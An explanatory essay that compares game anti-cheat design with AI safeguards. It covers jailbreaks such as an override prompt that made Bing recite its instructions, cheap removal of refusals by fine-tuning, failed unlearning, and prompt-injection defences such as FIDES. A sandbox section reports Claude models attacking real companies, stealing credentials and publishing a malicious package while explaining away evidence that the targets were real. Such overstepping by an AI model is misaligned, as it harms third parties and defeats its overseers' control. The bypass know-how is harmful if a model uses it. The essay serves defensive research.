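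### When the attacker can only send text

Users of a hosted model cannot access its activations or weights. But the network that processes a user's text also determines whether the model follows it. Williams-King and colleagues compare this arrangement to memory corruption, one of the oldest and most common software faults.

A program written in C can reserve memory for 100 numbers and then, because of a programmer's mistake, write a 101st. The extra number overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may be a value that outsiders were never meant to change. Attackers exploit such errors to make the computer run their data as if it were part of the program. Memory errors account for about 70% of the software vulnerabilities reported each year, and decades of patches and defences have not eliminated them. According to Williams-King and colleagues, programmers can prevent them by formally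 verifying the code, which is very laborious, or by writing it in a language such as Rust, whose compiler rejects programs that could make this kind of mistake.

Nobody has an equivalent compiler for prompts. In 2023, a user told Microsoft's Bing assistant to ignore its instructions and asked what was written at the beginning of the document. The assistant said its instructions were confidential and permanent, then recited them. In 2024, OpenAI introduced an "instruction hierarchy" to help its models tell the developer's instructions from the user's. But the hierarchy is another learned tendency, and jailbreaks continued to exploit models' confusion between the two kinds of instructions.

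Safety training also comes late, so it covers far fewer kinds of input than the model learned to handle in pretraining. Williams-King and colleagues asked GPT-4o for tools to break into a car. It refused requests in English and in Japanese, but answered a Japanese request that asked for a reply in English. They suspect that the safety training included examples in each language but none with a request in one and a reply in the other. They see the same problem in the internet's routing system, which engineers designed without protection against dishonest network operators and which has been expensive to secure ever since.

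The comparison with memory corruption explains why jailbreaks persist better than it predicts how often they work. A model may refuse a jailbreak on one attempt and comply on the next, so a developer can make attacks less reliable without preventing them entirely. Williams-King and colleagues predicted that attackers would keep winning until developers built more principled defences. Bengio and colleagues studied prompt injections, which they define as inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards. They report that the success rate against major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 fell slightly over time, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

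### What refusal training offers that a filter does not

With refusal training, the model that carries out a request also decides whether to refuse it, so anything it has understood about the conversation can affect that decision. A separate filter has to interpret the request itself, and a small classifier may miss a meaning that the larger model picks up. Zhao and colleagues found that models still represented requests as harmful under jailbreaks that had defeated their refusals, which is some evidence that this understanding is sturdy. The gradual decisions of gpt-oss-20b also suggest this, because the outcome depended on reasoning about the particular request.

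Refusal training can also act at every step of a task. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Rescorla describes a loop in which the model writes a request for a tool, a program around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues, all without notifying the user. Because every tool call starts as text from the model, a trained refusal can stop a job whose purpose becomes clear only at the tenth step, whereas a filter that reads only the user's first message and the final answer cannot stop it there.

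*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested a trained safeguard on dangerous material that a model encounters while working. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters and applied circuit breaking to some of them. This method adds small modules to several layers of a model. It trains them to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and to turn activations on dangerous text at right angles to their original direction, which scrambles the model's processing of that text.

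The test had 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological threats. In one version, each question came with the abstract containing the answer. Models that had never learned the subject, because researchers had filtered it out of their training data, did well once they had the abstract. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking failed to give the answer even with the abstract.

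A safeguard in the weights also doesn't need a second system, which saves time and money. *SafePred* (2026) compared several separate guardrails for agents that operate computers. The simpler ones were quick but only moderately protective, and the more protective ones used more tokens and took longer. Reasoning about safety rules uses tokens too, so the saving is probably smaller for a reasoning model than for an older chat model.

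A developer could recover much of this with an external monitor that is as large as the model and reads the whole conversation and every tool call. The developer would then be paying to run two large models, but would get a second judgement, and a text that misleads the model might not mislead the monitor.

Refusals also cover only what the developer trained the model to refuse. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from trying to develop software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a small, weakly defended simulated company network.

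### How little it takes to remove refusals

Refusal training is a much weaker safeguard once the attacker has the weights. Rescorla estimates that training a leading model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Removing its refusals costs almost nothing by comparison. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early open-weight model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing.

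Newer models have not become much more expensive to alter. An April 2026 evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reported that an expert needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to cut the model's refusals on standard tests from 100% to 5%, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Microsoft researchers (2026) found that training on a single, fairly mild example weakened refusals across many categories that the example did not mention. The Stack reported that this worked on all 15 open-weight models they tried, from six families, without materially reducing the models' usefulness.

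Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has altered. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that their safeguards had been removed. Tags are a rough guide, and the count does not show how many of these models could help with serious harm. Removing refusals takes skill, but this protects the public less than it first appears to because, as with game cheats, one capable person can do the work and thousands can download the result.

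Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove refusals by accident, even when all the training data is harmless. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents may therefore end up with a less safe model.

### Tests of tamper-resistant training

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make refusals survive further training. One method, TAR, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during the model's original training and adjusts the weights to make the simulated attack less effective. Researchers have proposed dozens of these defences in the past few years, and have often reported that their own withstood thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them.

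The teams' results were also hard to compare because they had used different attacks and measures. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same set of tests on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. They used nine kinds of tampering, from harmless fine-tuning to deliberate attacks, and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model.

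A tampered model counted only if it kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this condition, the search could produce models that complied with everything but were too damaged to be of much use. Qwen3-8B's accuracy, for instance, fell from 59% to 18%.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Greater size did not protect the few larger models tested. Training on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its eight-billion-parameter counterpart.

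The existing defences made little difference. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model answered only about 18% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Another defence, CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, kept the model's abilities. After harmless fine-tuning, its average score was 0.26, better than the undefended model's 0.35, but under deliberate attack both models scored 0.85.

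Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to each of three models. On two of the models, four of the defences changed the average score under attack by at most 0.04. Two others reduced the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro to below 10%, and the attacks still largely worked.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples in the data. After the team tuned a defence called Booster for this attack, it cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on Llama-3-8B only from 0.56 to 0.41. Data like this might come from a careless company, or from a customer trying to slip a few harmful examples past a hosted fine-tuning service, so the defences could be useful in those cases. Against the same attack at full strength, every tuned and untuned version scored at least 0.82.

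An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that some safeguards against fine-tuning suppressed dangerous answers but left the underlying knowledge in place, where simpler attacks could still bring it out. The study's defence prepares the model for one of these simpler attacks during training. It made both kinds of attack less successful, but an attack could still bring out the knowledge as long as the model holds it.

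### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning aims to address that difficulty by training a finished model further to remove its knowledge of a chosen subject and keep the rest. Researchers often test it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that are related to biological threats but harmless in themselves. Immediately after unlearning, models do badly on these questions, as intended.

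Knowledge that unlearning is meant to remove can be recovered easily. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, that regained most of its hazardous abilities after fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Another attack, which changed none of the weights, brought accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. A model cannot learn biology from unrelated examples, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The survey concludes that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as refusal training does.

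Two other studies reached similar results with a wider range of methods. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that some slowed relearning under certain training settings, but none prevented it once the attacker had tried enough settings. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), none of the tested methods withstood fine-tuning, including K-FADE, which the study introduced.

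Unlearning can also have side effects. Words from the forgotten subject may spoil the model's answers to harmless questions that contain them.

The survey attributes the weakness of NPO, another standard method, to the narrow region of possible weights in which the model suppresses the subject. A small change to the weights is enough to push the model out of that region. A sturdier approach looks for weights that keep suppressing the subject even after the most damaging small change.

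*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which stresses the value of flat regions, tested a hardened version of NPO on a seven-billion-parameter model. Plain NPO's score for effective unlearning fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three passes through the relearning data. Hardening made a real difference against a small attack with 60 relearning examples, after which plain NPO scored 0.37 and the hardened version scored 0.64.

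O'Brien and colleagues tested a far larger fine-tuning attack, using about 300 million tokens of biology text and up to 10,000 steps, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end processors. Models whose training data had been filtered to exclude the subject resisted the attack much better than the others. Circuit breaking, the method that had stopped models from using a biology abstract in the prompt, failed quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned on unrelated Wikipedia text. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant passage.

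Unlearning is more useful to a host, which keeps control of the weights. If a customer's fine-tuning restores the unlearned knowledge, the host can reapply the K-FADE update with little extra work before making the model available. Someone running a downloaded copy has no reason to reapply it.

### Why open weights reverse the lesson from games

Game companies get their most reliable checks by moving them from the player's computer to the server. Placing AI safeguards outside the model is less reliable when the weights are downloadable because, as Rescorla observes, the user can omit the filter.

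*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the model in two set-ups. On Moonshot's own service, the company's filter was active. When a different company hosted the official weights, there was no such filter, and nobody had to break anything to remove it.

In an open model, a safeguard is therefore stronger in the weights than in a separate filter. Hossain and colleagues concentrate on defences that developers apply before release, because defences that act during or after fine-tuning work only if the developer controls the fine-tuning. The advantage over a filter is modest, since an attacker needs only a few hundred dollars and some expertise to remove a safeguard from the weights, and needs neither to remove a filter. Adding knowledge that the model never acquired is harder, because the attacker has to find it and teach it to the model.

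Refusal training is still worth doing in open models. It can prevent casual misuse, and a defence such as CRL may reduce accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning. The argument against relying on it is that anyone can use a single altered copy, including people who could not have altered the model themselves. Some open models also start with weak safeguards. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's built-in safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, in areas that included weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism.

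*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open models would miss the real weakness, which is fine-tuning itself. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's own service, compromised a model's safety training. Hosted models do share this weakness. But a host can screen customers' training examples, although attackers can write ones that look innocent, and it can repair or withdraw the altered model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once people have downloaded it.

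*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, deliberately fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and then tested it. The altered model performed worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability level for biological risk. This kind of test is useful even if someone later removes the model's refusals, but it covers only the attack methods known at the time. If someone finds a better way to bring out dangerous abilities, it will also work on the weights already released, and *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that the developer cannot recall them.

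## What the server decides and what it withholds

A game company cannot recall the clients on its players' computers, so it tries to keep anything important out of them. Its server can calculate every result itself, which leaves the client none to falsify. The server can also withhold information until the player is entitled to it, so a wallhack has less to show. Nobody has to detect the kinds of cheat that these defences remove. AI developers have similar defences. They can use a program outside the model to control which of its actions take place, and they can keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights or keep the weights on their own machines.

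### Working out the shot on the server

*Game Security* (Appleby, 2020), an overview for the security company NCC Group, gives the example of a client that reports to the server that it has shot another player and dealt 200 damage. If the server accepts this, a cheater can send the message without aiming or even holding a gun. In a server-authoritative design, the client reports only that the player fired in a certain direction. The server then uses its own record of the player's position and weapon to work out whether the shot hits anyone and how much damage it does. A cheater can still choose the direction of the shot, as any player can.

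*Comparative Study of Anti-cheat Methods in Video Games* (Lehtonen, 2020) describes the same mistake in a mobile strategy game. The phone plays out the battle and sends the server a message with a true-or-false field for whether the player won, so a cheater only has to change "false" to "true". In the safer version, the phone sends each move and attack, and the server plays out the battle. A cheater who edits those messages can only replace one legal action with another, because the server rejects the illegal ones.

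To try this out, Lehtonen wrote a small game in which three players take turns guessing a number from 0 to 100. The server picks the number and tells everyone whether each guess was too high or too low. Players send each guess in a packet with the message type, the match, a token identifying the player, and the number guessed. The server checks that it is that player's turn before accepting the guess.

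Lehtonen deleted that check, guessed 54 in the ordinary client and recorded the traffic, where the guess was easy to find at the end of a packet. He then wrote a short script that sent the same packet 101 times, with a different number at the end each time. One of them had to be right, so the sender won. The deleted check was a single line of code that would have made the server ignore every guess made out of turn.

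This was a toy game with a fault its author had put there, so it is not evidence of how common such faults are. It does show that a server has authority only over what its programmers remembered to check. Lehtonen warns that a team converting an existing game may easily miss something.

The 1-to-4 ratings in his thesis cover four more criteria besides resistance to tampering. These are the scores for the four server-side methods, with the kernel driver for comparison:

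| Method | Resists tampering | Easy to build | Low overhead | Respects privacy | Suits many games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not trusting the client | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Protocol that sends only what is needed | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Encrypting network traffic | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Statistics on players' behaviour | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Kernel driver on the player's computer | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

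Lehtonen lists encryption among the server-side methods, but it scores only a 2 for resisting tampering because the client needs the key to read the traffic and the cheater controls the client.

The two methods with a 4 in that column have the lowest scores for overhead. A popular strategy game may have hundreds of thousands of battles in progress. A server that plays them all out needs far more computing power than one that only records the winners, and it has to exchange a message with the player for every action. Lehtonen thinks a company might reasonably let the phone decide the outcome if many of its customers have expensive or unreliable connections, as in parts of Southeast Asia, though cheap cloud computing has made server costs a weaker reason to do so.

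Players notice network delay more than the computing itself. Appleby writes that the more the client can do by itself, the smoother the game feels. Many games therefore move the player's own character on the screen immediately while sending the input to the server.

A server can also have faults. Lehtonen cites a bug in Valve's Source engine, which many shooters use. The engine reserved too little memory for packets that arrived in fragments, so a cheater could overflow that memory and run malicious code.

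### Withholding what the player cannot see

Server authority does not stop a wallhack, because a wallhack only reads data the client already has. Appleby's solution, which Raymond urged for Quake, is for the server not to send data about players who don't need to be shown.

In Riot's Valorant, a system called fog of war stops the server from sending a player the position of an opponent hidden behind a wall. The server starts sending the position shortly before the two players come into view of each other.

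The server has to send an opponent's position slightly early because of connection delay, the problem Carmack met with Quake. If two players each run at five metres a second and messages take a tenth of a second to arrive, each player can move half a metre in that time. The server therefore has to treat both as if they might already be half a metre further on, and reveal them if they could see each other from there. At three tenths of a second, the margin grows to a metre and a half each, and a player using a wallhack gets correspondingly more warning.

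If the server waits until the last moment instead, it can create a different unfairness. In Lehtonen's example, two players approach the same corner from opposite sides. The server sends each the other's position at the same time, but the player with the faster connection sees his opponent a few milliseconds sooner, which may decide the fight. Lehtonen concludes that a shooter game should keep nearby players' positions in the client's memory and protect them in other ways. Valorant, for example, uses a hidden page map controlled by Vanguard. Turn-based games don't have this problem and can send each fact when the player needs it.

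The BlackMirror prototype avoids the delay by moving the job of withholding positions from the server to a sealed region of the processor in the player's own computer.

Streaming withholds the most, because the whole game runs on the company's machines and the player's device only sends button presses and receives video. Lehtonen considers this the most effective defence, since the player's computer no longer holds any game data to read or alter. But every movement has to travel to the server and back before the player sees it, which makes fast shooters uncomfortable to play. Customers also lose control of the games they buy, and when the streaming service OnLive closed, its customers could no longer play theirs.

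None of this affects aimbots. The server correctly determines that the aimbot's shot hit, and it could not have withheld the opponent's position because the opponent was in plain view. Even a streamed game has to show the opponent on the screen, where a pixelbot can find him.

### Treating the model's actions as requests

An AI agent's tool call, like a message from the client in a server-authoritative game, is only a request. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application around the model is responsible for running the tool or refusing to. A developer can add a permission check before the tool runs that, for example, lets an agent read a calendar but not delete anything from it. Developers can also run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits which files and machines any program inside it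 can reach.

Computer security has an old standard for such checks. In 1972, a study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor, the component that decides whether to allow an action, and set three conditions for trusting it. The Next Web's *Aligning the model was never going to govern it*, an opinion piece, applies them to AI:

- Nobody can tamper with it. A model fails this condition because it reads instructions and data in the same stream of text, so a document can override the rules it is supposed to enforce.
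- Every action has to go through it. A model with tools may instead use its own authority on behalf of whoever wrote the text in front of it. Security engineers have called such a program a confused deputy since 1988.
- It is small enough for people to verify completely. Nobody can do that with billions of weights.

The piece concludes that the check belongs in a small policy engine between the model and whatever it acts on. The engine compares each proposed action with the organisation's rules and the agent's permissions for the task, and logs the decision.

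That is a sound argument against using the model as its own gatekeeper. But the piece also assumes that the architecture guarantees the three properties. An external engine is always invoked only if somebody has closed every other route to the outside, and it is tamperproof only if the agent cannot edit its settings. Both conditions depend on the particular installation, so engineers have to keep checking them.

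Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built an agent, FIDES, that follows this approach to defend against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails tells the agent to ignore its instructions and forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

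FIDES labels every piece of data to record whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. Once untrusted text enters the model's conversation, the whole conversation counts as untrusted. Before any tool with serious consequences runs, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy, which may forbid sending messages from an untrusted conversation. The check does not depend on whether the text looks malicious. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes such designs as replacing content inspection with provenance, the record of where each input came from.

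On its own, that rule would make an email assistant almost useless, because the assistant could not act once it had read any message. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have a second, quarantined model process the text. The quarantined model has no tools, so instructions hidden in the text cannot make it send or delete anything.

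Some tasks depend on what the text says. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting requested in the latest emails, the planning model needs a yes or no on whether there is a request, which the quarantined model can provide. An attacker may be able to turn a no into a yes, but cannot fit a command into that answer. The quarantined model then extracts the date and names into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without reading it. Strictly, even the yes is untrusted because it came from an untrusted email, so the policy has to make an exception for it.

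Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 tasks that an attacker tries to inject. They used GPT-4o for every test and measured task completion separately, without attacks. The version they tested did not restrict the quarantined model to fixed answer formats, a restriction that most of the tasks did not need.

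| Agent | Successful injections | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Basic, with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks in both agents but made the agents less useful. FIDES's variables restored some of the lost usefulness. The best defence without guarantees, which asks the model at the start to discard any tools it will not need, let 20 injections through.

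The zeros mean that no attack broke the policy. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successes against the fully protected FIDES, but the researchers examined such cases by hand and discounted those in which the software had blocked the action, the policy had permitted it (a Slack message with no link, for instance), or the attack had changed only some wording. They had also marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company deploying an agent can't label its data this way because it doesn't know what attacks it will face, and if it trusts the wrong source, the check will let the attack through.

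Averaged over the four settings, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of its tasks and the fully protected FIDES about 50%. Some of this drop came from GPT-4o confusing variable names and making unnecessary tool calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16, and newer models should do better still. But a better model will not help with many of the banking tasks, because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

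Labels also do little to stop one kind of attack, which *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls judgment manipulation. An agent has to read data to make decisions, and false or slanted data can change a decision without containing any command. If a user asks for the best hotel and a hotel's web page lies about its rivals, the agent may book the wrong one. As with an aimbot, each action is permitted, and the problem is how it was chosen. Costa and colleagues acknowledge something similar in their email example, where an attacker could still get the quarantined model to write an empty summary.

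### A sandbox with an open route

In the first seven months of 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests that Anthropic believed were sealed off from the internet. The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude's prompts described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected.

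In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, found the real website, and attacked it in four runs. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of company data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model, for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

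In July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found these cases. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case, which the first search had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

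These models used a connection to the internet that nobody knew was there, so they did not have to defeat the sandbox. The sandbox failed the reference monitor's second condition because traffic over that connection did not pass through any check, and better rules for the traffic that was checked would have made no difference.

Anthropic had left off the classifiers that accompany its released models to measure what the models could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

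The models' own training was a poor substitute. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its view, concluding that the models had explained away evidence to the contrary and acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked as intended.

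It also tested which of its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A firewall that drops all outgoing traffic cannot be misled this way because it does not read the model's reasoning.

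Under Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, a test environment should have no connection except to the model itself, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, preferably inside a second sandbox, and confirm that the exercise can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for a solution outside the environment. In the prompt, they should forbid the model to use the internet rather than claim it has no access. For its own tests, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave the environment. When it flags one, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person.

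Correct configuration may not be enough. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's search, OpenAI's models escaped from a properly sealed sandbox through a previously unknown flaw.

### Leaving knowledge out of the weights

A game server withholds a position by not sending it to the client. A model's developer can similarly withhold knowledge of a dangerous subject by removing texts about it from the data before training. The models that resisted fine-tuning so well in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments were trained on data filtered this way.

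O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. A simple program then searched every training document for these terms. About nine in ten documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training set. The researchers could either have a small classifier, trained on 198,184 examples, judge each remaining document or discard them all. Discarding them all was quicker but removed more harmless science.

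The stricter filter used the word list alone and removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a final stage that contained more scientific text. The other filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed 5% there. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% of the computing that training required.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and compared them with an unfiltered model of the same size. They had to adapt the standard test of threat-related biology because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. On a harder version, in which the model judges each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge or common sense. Further training on Wikipedia text did not bring the biology back, because the models had no suppressed knowledge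 of it.

They also tried to teach the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the threat-related papers to include errors, then mixed these into the final stage of training. This failed, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the style of the subject to guess better.

Later work suggests that removing whole documents is wasteful. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. An otherwise harmless article may contain one dangerous passage, and models can learn from short passages, as GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents.

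Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove it from models without damaging their knowledge of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, which were either left in as context that the model did not learn to predict or replaced with a placeholder. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, then estimated how much compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model trained with placeholders, an ordinary model would need about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Filtering whole documents instead gave a fraction of about 1/30.

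The largest filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, and their answers to patients' questions were correct a tenth as often as those of an unfiltered model. Their scores in biology and other subjects did not noticeably fall. They were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, although earlier research on toxic text had suggested that a model needs some familiarity with a subject to refuse it properly.

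The figure of 7,000 measures how far behind the model is after its original training, not how much more effort an attacker needs to teach it medicine afterwards. Rathi and Radford report that their models were only about ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Both forms of filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest was still tiny by current standards.

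*Bergson* (2026) offers some support for filtering individual tokens. It trained one of O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered models on threat-related biology and estimated how much each token contributed to what the model learned. Removing the highest-scoring tokens set the model back about 21 times as much as removing tokens at random. A few passages evidently account for much of what the model learns, so a filter that can find them can remove less text.

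O'Brien and colleagues' test with biology abstracts showed that filtering has a clear limit, because the user can supply the missing text and an agent with a search tool can fetch it unaided. The researchers reply that a person who can find the text that way could have read it without the model. That is fair for a simple fact, but less reassuring when the person needs help to understand the text or combine it with other texts.

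A game server can also reveal a position when a player needs it, whereas a filtered model lacks the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a model could train it without the dangerous material, keep that material in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it trusts. This is closer to how a game server works than anything possible with open weights.

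It is hard to tell how much of this developers do. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well the filtering had worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes removing duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future versions.

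### Keeping the weights on the server

A hosted model is like a streamed game. All the computation happens on the company's machines and the customer receives only the result, so the customer can't alter the weights. The company can also send a questionable request to a weaker model.

This protection lasts only while the weights stay on the server, because a stolen copy is as easy to alter as a downloaded one. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold its weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It now has to consider both thieves and its own models, which might try to break out.

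Hosting an AI model withholds information less reliably than streaming a game does. The game's code determines what is in the picture sent to the player, so an opponent behind a wall is not shown, whatever buttons the player presses. Hosting keeps a model's weights secret, but its answers depend on the user's words, and the right words may draw out knowledge the company meant to withhold.

### Why text has no ammunition rule

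A game server can enforce the rule that a player's ammunition never exceeds 100. The server stores the number, the designers decided what it means, and any value above 100 is wrong regardless of who the player is or what he intends. A programmer can write the check in one line, and it will flag an honest player only if the game has a bug.

Some rules for AI agents are just as exact. A program can refuse any payment above a set sum, or any connection to a machine that is not on an approved list. FIDES's rules are also exact, because they depend on where the data came from and which tool the model is trying to call. Developers can therefore manage some dangers by restricting an agent's actions. For example, stopping an agent from sending a file to a stranger is easier than deciding whether the file is sensitive.

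A program has nothing comparable to count in harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues write that harmfulness is inherently contextual. Their filter's word list, an exact rule, flagged 9.4% of the documents in the final stage of training, and the classifier then passed almost half of those as harmless. The same paragraph on how a virus spreads could appear in a hospital's hygiene manual or in a plan for an attack. What a reader can do with it also depends on what they already know and what they ask next.

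The developer can replace the word list with a better classifier, but a classifier's output is an estimate, so someone has to choose the score at which it blocks an answer. A lower threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones. Game designers don't need such a threshold to check ammunition, but they do need one to tell an aimbot from a very good player.

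## Detecting cheats from play

Because an aimbot sends the server only legal moves, the game company has to record how people play and judge whether a human could have played that way. This judgement is an estimate, so a cheater may go undetected and an honest player may lose their account.

### What gives a cheater away

Experienced players can often recognise a cheater by watching a recording of the match. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Identify As A Human Does*, built a detector called HAWK that imitates them. It works on Valve's shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO) and reads the replay file of each match, which holds every player's position, direction of view and shots from moment to moment. Among other things, HAWK measures:

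- how long a player takes to fire after first seeing an opponent, and how much that time varies;
- how far the player's aim turns before the first shot and the first hit;
- which parts of the body the shots hit;
- how many kills go through walls or smoke.

Cheaters typically react faster and more consistently than honest players, and many aimbot users set the cheat to lock onto the head. In Zhang and colleagues' example match, the cheaters were on guard mainly just before a fight, because they knew when it was coming, and they rarely used grenades. Experts also look for mismatched skills, as when a player moves around the map like a beginner but aims with extraordinary accuracy.

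### Valve's jury

In 2012, Valve began asking trusted CS:GO players to judge other players through a review system called Overwatch (unrelated to Blizzard's game). Each reviewer watched an anonymous recording of eight rounds and voted on whether the suspect had cheated. Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive* summarises a 2018 talk on the system by Valve programmer John McDonald. A statistical model combined the votes, and Valve required about 99.8% confidence to convict, though convictions typically reached 99.999%.

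Juries convicted in only 15% to 30% of the cases that came from player reports, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. After several years, Valve had a large collection of recordings with verdicts, which it used to train a model, VACnet, to find cases more likely to end in conviction.

For each shot, VACnet receives the weapon, the distance, the result (a miss, a hit or a headshot) and the vertical and horizontal changes in the player's aim. The aim data runs from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after it. One shot is weak evidence, so the model uses 140 shots from an eight-round window to estimate how likely a jury is to convict. Valve sent players with high scores to Overwatch, where people still gave the verdict.

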